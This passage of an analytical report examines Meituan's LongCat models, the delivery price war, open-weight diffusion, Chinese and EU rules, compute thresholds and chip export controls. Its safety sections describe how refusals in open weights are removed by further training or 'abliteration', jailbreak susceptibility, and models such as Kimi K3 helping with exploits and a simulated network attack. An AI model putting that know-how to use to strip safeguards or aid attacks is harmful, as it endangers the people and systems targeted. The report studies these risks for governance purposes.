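Chinese regulators criticised the price war as a "race to the bottom", and The Standard (2026) reported signs that it was easing by early 2026. In August, Chen said further official guidance on subsidies would help bring competition back to quality and service. Meituan had returned to profit in the second quarter, although subsidies across the industry were still well above their 2024 level.

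AI entered the contest mainly as a new way to place an order. Alibaba lets people order food through its Qwen chatbot app. This threatens Meituan because the owner of a chatbot can decide which delivery service gets the order. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 17.3 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, which MetaTrader's *Alibaba Q4 Earnings Fall Short of Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y* attributes mainly to instant commerce and the cost of winning users for Qwen.

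Meituan has two assistants, a separate app called Xiaomei and a helper inside the main app called Xiaotuan. Use of Xiaotuan was more than 60% higher over the October 2026 holiday than over the May holiday, but Meituan gave no absolute numbers. In June, Wang had admitted that AI in Meituan's products had not yet produced "the most explosive results". In November, the business outlet 第四波 (2026) concluded in *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* that Meituan had consumer AI products but no scale. Meituan has also agreed to take orders through Tencent's assistant Yuanbao and is testing a similar arrangement inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. These partnerships depend more on Meituan's couriers and restaurants than on its own language model.

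### Did the price war produce LongCat?

LongCat is older than the price war. Meituan was already using it internally at the start of 2024, about a year before JD delivered its first meals. In June 2023, the company had bought Light Year, a four-month-old start-up that Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen had set up to build a Chinese OpenAI. It paid $234 million in cash plus about $50 million of debt, according to TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder’s AI firm Light Year* (2023). Meituan said in its filing that it made the purchase partly to be more competitive in AI, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million* (2023).

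Meituan's purchase of Light Year is better evidence of the company's intentions than of LongCat's origins, because 第四波 traces Light Year's people to a different team, which works on AI companions, creative tools and a web browser. Even so, Meituan was not among the labs that began building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, a group Lambert described in the passage Willison quoted.

Meituan's hurry looks much more like a response to AI itself, and perhaps to R1, than to JD. The price war might still explain it, but the timing fits poorly here too. Insiders told KrASIA in March 2025 that the company had gone "all in" on AI since the start of the year, and KrASIA saw no aggressive new challengers in Meituan's markets at that point. Wang had also liked an intranet post about AI driving internet companies to extinction in stages.

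Wang's plan also changed little during the price war. In March 2025 he described three parts: AI for employees, AI in products, and Meituan's own language model. He listed the same three in August 2026. The 2025 plan already included an assistant covering all of Meituan's services, which he promised within the year. Alibaba's spending on Qwen has since made that assistant more important, so the contest helps explain what Meituan now uses LongCat for.

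Rivalry with JD and Alibaba does not explain the decision to publish. Both companies can download LongCat like anyone else, so an open model makes little sense as a way to compete with them. JD doesn't seem to have needed one to compete with Meituan. Brand and Lambert's three tiers of open-model developers for 2025 include Alibaba and Meituan but not JD, so any models JD published made little impression.

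### Who pays for it

Releasing LongCat openly earns Meituan very little directly, since other companies may host the model and charge for access without paying Meituan. Alibaba can recover some of the cost of Qwen through its cloud business, but Meituan has no public cloud. As 第四波 points out, cash from Meituan's local services has to cover all its AI investment.

That investment is large for a delivery company. Wang Puzhong, who runs the core local business, has put it at more than 10 billion yuan a year, much of it for chips and other hardware. For comparison, in the last quarter of 2025, when the price war was still going on, Meituan's selling and marketing costs were 14.4 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, and its research and development costs rose by 1.6 billion, partly because of AI. Big technology groups such as Tencent and Alibaba spend far more. Each put over 200 billion yuan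 into capital spending and research in the first nine months of 2026.

But publishing the weights adds little to Meituan's AI spending, most of which would be necessary anyway because the company wants the model for its own use. The objection therefore applies more to training LongCat than to giving it away, and the return has to come from lower costs and more orders.

Wang told shareholders in June 2026 that Meituan would not invest more in AI than it could afford. According to *美团王兴：与微信小微合作按计划推进* (赵, 2026), he said on 27 November that capital spending on AI would be lower in 2027 than in 2026, partly because Meituan had already secured some of the computing power it will need. He expects savings from AI to gradually cover the additional spending over the medium to long term.

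## What does the spread of such models mean for access to frontier capabilities and for safety governance?

Releases like LongCat matter beyond Meituan's own business because of diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developers who have it to everyone else. The argument that connects open weights to safety has four steps:

1. A growing number of developers can train models close to the frontier, and they publish the weights.
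2. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them.
3. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards.
4. So whatever the best closed models can do, anyone with the right hardware can do some months later, even if the leading labs restrict their own models.

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly release powerful models. They name 13 and leave out Meituan, although their ranking of the best open models includes LongCat-Flash.

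They also found that 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. This figure is better evidence of what developers like to work with than of frontier capabilities, since many derivatives start from small Qwen models. LongCat-2.0 is far more capable than those, but its Hugging Face page showed only 1,479 downloads in a month. "Anyone" in the fourth step means anyone who can rent a large server or pay a company that hosts the model.

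### How many months behind?

The best estimates of how far Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

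The gap varies a lot by task. These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

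GLM-5.2 has nearly caught up on science questions, but its ExploitBench score is little more than half that of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. CAISI ran these tests with the American companies' external filters off. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so the practical gap for a would-be attacker may be smaller than the gap in scores.

There is no comparable estimate for LongCat. In Meituan's own results, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, compared with 57.3 for Opus 4.6, but trailed Opus 4.6 on web search and science questions. Taken at face value, these results would put LongCat-2.0 roughly five months behind. But developers' figures tend to be flattering. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into the training data.

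### What users gain and what they risk

The most obvious benefit of such models is lower cost. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. By the following spring, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results across the seven ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Meinhardt and colleagues expect low- and middle-income countries to benefit most, because few organisations there can train an advanced model themselves. Richer countries use the models too, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Open weights also make users less dependent on a few American companies, though they may come to depend on another supplier. For example, customers who buy access to DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud service in South Africa rely on Huawei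 much as they would otherwise rely on OpenAI.

Open weights also let researchers check a model more independently than they could a closed one. CAISI, for example, could download GLM-5.2, run it on its own servers and reproduce two of Zhipu's published scores.

The same freedom to modify a model reduces some concerns about Chinese models and makes others worse. Chinese developers must train their models to respect the state's limits on political content, and the released weights retain those limits. Meinhardt and colleagues note that users can remove this censorship fairly easily and that many business customers don't mind it. Data security is mainly a problem for people who use a developer's own app or online service, which may send their data to China. Running the weights locally largely avoids this. There is no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors.

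Misuse is harder to deal with because the person running the model wants its safeguards removed. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 and found it well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model did not refuse to help with exploits and attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes another test, in which the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers gave the model initial access.

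These tests show what a model can do under favourable conditions, but they don't measure how often attackers use open models. Attackers might also gain access to closed models, for instance through stolen or resold accounts, so keeping weights private would not prevent all misuse. The test results support moderate concern about misuse, but none of them is specifically about LongCat.

### What Meituan disclosed about safety

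According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, Meituan trained LongCat-Flash to sort sensitive requests into more than 40 categories and match each to one of five responses: comply, comply with a guideline, refuse softly, refuse softly with a guideline, or refuse outright. The example requests came from public text, government question-and-answer material, Meituan's internal reports on business risks, and hostile prompts written by language models. Software labelled the requests, and people checked the labels and reviewed the model answers before training.

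Meituan then tested the result on private questions in four areas. Higher scores are better:

| Area | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (violence, hate, self-harm) | 83.98 | 82.79 | 80.82 | 53.91 | 56.19 | 66.56 |
| Criminal (illegal acts, terrorism) | 91.24 | 87.83 | 89.13 | 77.19 | 81.58 | 87.58 |
| Misinformation | 81.72 | 83.17 | 77.76 | 42.68 | 45.49 | 54.91 |
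| Privacy | 93.98 | 98.80 | 98.80 | 96.39 | 98.80 | 100.00 |

LongCat came first in two areas and last in privacy, though its privacy result is less bad than that ranking suggests. All six privacy scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, on which LongCat would have got five wrong, Kimi K2 three and DeepSeek one.

The large gaps in the other areas are also difficult to interpret. Meituan wrote both the questions and the policy it trained LongCat to follow, and it does not explain how it scored the answers. If it scored them against its own policy, a model whose developer has a different policy would lose points for answers that policy allows.

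These tests measure whether a model responds properly to a harmful request, but not how much damage it could do if it complied, for example by finding software flaws or giving useful advice on making a pathogen. That potential for damage matters more for an open-weight model, because refusals are easy to remove. Users can train the model further on examples of compliance, or use a method called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppresses it. CAISI therefore warns that its own safeguard tests show only how easy misuse is through prompts alone.

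Meituan seems to have disclosed less since then. Its model card for LongCat-2.0 contains no safety results, only advice that developers should assess accuracy, safety and fairness before using the model in sensitive settings. 秦's account of LongCat-2.5 describes its coding, vision and speed but no safety tests. Yicai reported that Meituan had published that model's weights under the MIT licence by 10 November, eight days after launch.

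Meituan's rivals vary in how much they report about safety. DeepSeek published a 12-page safety report with the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, but Zhipu reported no results on safeguards or cyber capabilities for GLM-5.2.

### Outside evaluations

Outside testers have concentrated on the better-known Chinese labs. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a CAISI finding that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as susceptible as comparable American models to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent. But it refused none of the ten practical exploit-writing tasks CAISI set without an obviously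 malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Zhipu models among its publications, but none of a Meituan model.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies rather than models. Its winter 2025 AI Safety Index gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, C plus. The index covered eight companies but not Meituan, so nearly everything known about LongCat's safety comes from Meituan itself.

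### Chinese and European rules

China's main rules apply to services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep illegal content out of its answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks, many of them political. Under that standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it is not meant to answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

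These rules bind LongCat's public chat service, and they help explain why Meituan's safety work concentrates on refusals. They do much less to constrain someone abroad who downloads and changes the weights.

The European Union's AI Act covers published models, including free ones that a foreign company makes available in the EU. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model against hostile use, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can try to rebut the presumption. Open models are exempt from much of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

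Six operations per active parameter per training token, the formula used earlier for LongCat-Flash, gives these totals:

| Model and source of token count | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash, technical report | 27 billion | 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0, launch announcement | 48 billion | 30 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0, model card | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |

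LongCat-Flash is at about a third of the threshold. LongCat-2.0 could be above or below it, depending on which of Meituan's figures is right. Both figures are minimums, given as "more than" 30 trillion and "more than" 35 trillion.

The formula also omits some computation, including the extra that attention needs on very long texts and any training after the main run. For LongCat-Flash-Thinking, reinforcement learning added nearly 20% to the original total. A similar addition would bring even the lower estimate for LongCat-2.0 to about 1.04 × 10²⁵, so the model is probably just over the threshold. If LongCat-2.5 started from the same weights, its several trillion tokens of further training make it more likely to be over the threshold.

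Whether a model crosses the compute threshold does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. LongCat-Flash was among the best open models of 2025 on the Arena, and its training used a third of the threshold amount. Enforcement is also difficult because, although the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market since August 2026, it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

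### Are agreements among a few labs enough?

Voluntary agreements have been one of the main tools of AI safety governance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments that December. Meituan had no public model at the time, and its model card for LongCat-2.0 mentions neither agreement.

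LongCat is the best argument that agreements among existing labs to hold back dangerous capabilities are no longer enough. Few people associated Meituan with AI, yet within a few months of its first release it had a model near the top of the Arena. A newcomer like Meituan could have published a capability that the existing labs had agreed to withhold.

One reply is that few companies push the open frontier forward. The models that CAISI and its British partner found to be the strongest from China, or the strongest open ones, came from Moonshot and Zhipu. An agreement among those two, DeepSeek and Alibaba would cover most of the models that advance the frontier. But if the next-best developers are only months behind, the agreement would delay the spread of a capability by months, unless they joined too. That delay may still be useful if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software.

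The Chinese government could also impose rules on all Chinese developers at once. Meinhardt and colleagues see no sign of an imminent policy change, but they think a serious accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly.

Agreements on testing look more promising than agreements to withhold models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and Meituan did the same with LongCat-2.5. An interval like this lets outside evaluators test a model while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. Eight days is very short for such testing, and a longer wait would cost a company like Meituan little, because it makes its money from other businesses.

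### Do Chinese chips defeat export controls?

American export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI by limiting access to the best chips. LongCat-2.0 seems to show that they have failed. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Meituan trained the model on 50,000 Chinese-made processors. The Chinese chip companies Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their hardware could run it.

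Meituan reports that the training run processed more than a trillion tokens a day. That comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day, nearly three times the rate for LongCat-Flash.

It took a lot of chips, however. If all 50,000 were working, each performed roughly 67 trillion useful operations a second. By the same formula, when DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, it got about 340 trillion from each Nvidia H800, a chip that Nvidia had already weakened to comply with the export controls. The comparison is rough, partly because DeepSeek used less precise arithmetic to save time, but a fivefold difference is too large to dismiss. Companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if Chinese factories can produce enough and engineers can get them to work together.

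Other Chinese labs appear to lack a good substitute for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not train V4-pro on domestic chips, as Shen reports, and labs still complain of a shortage of Nvidia chips.

The chip controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese developers without keeping them from building models near the frontier. LongCat-2.0 weakens the case for relying on the controls, because it shows that a rich and determined company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips. Once such a company publishes the weights, the controls do little to stop others from using the model, since running it takes far less hardware than training it.
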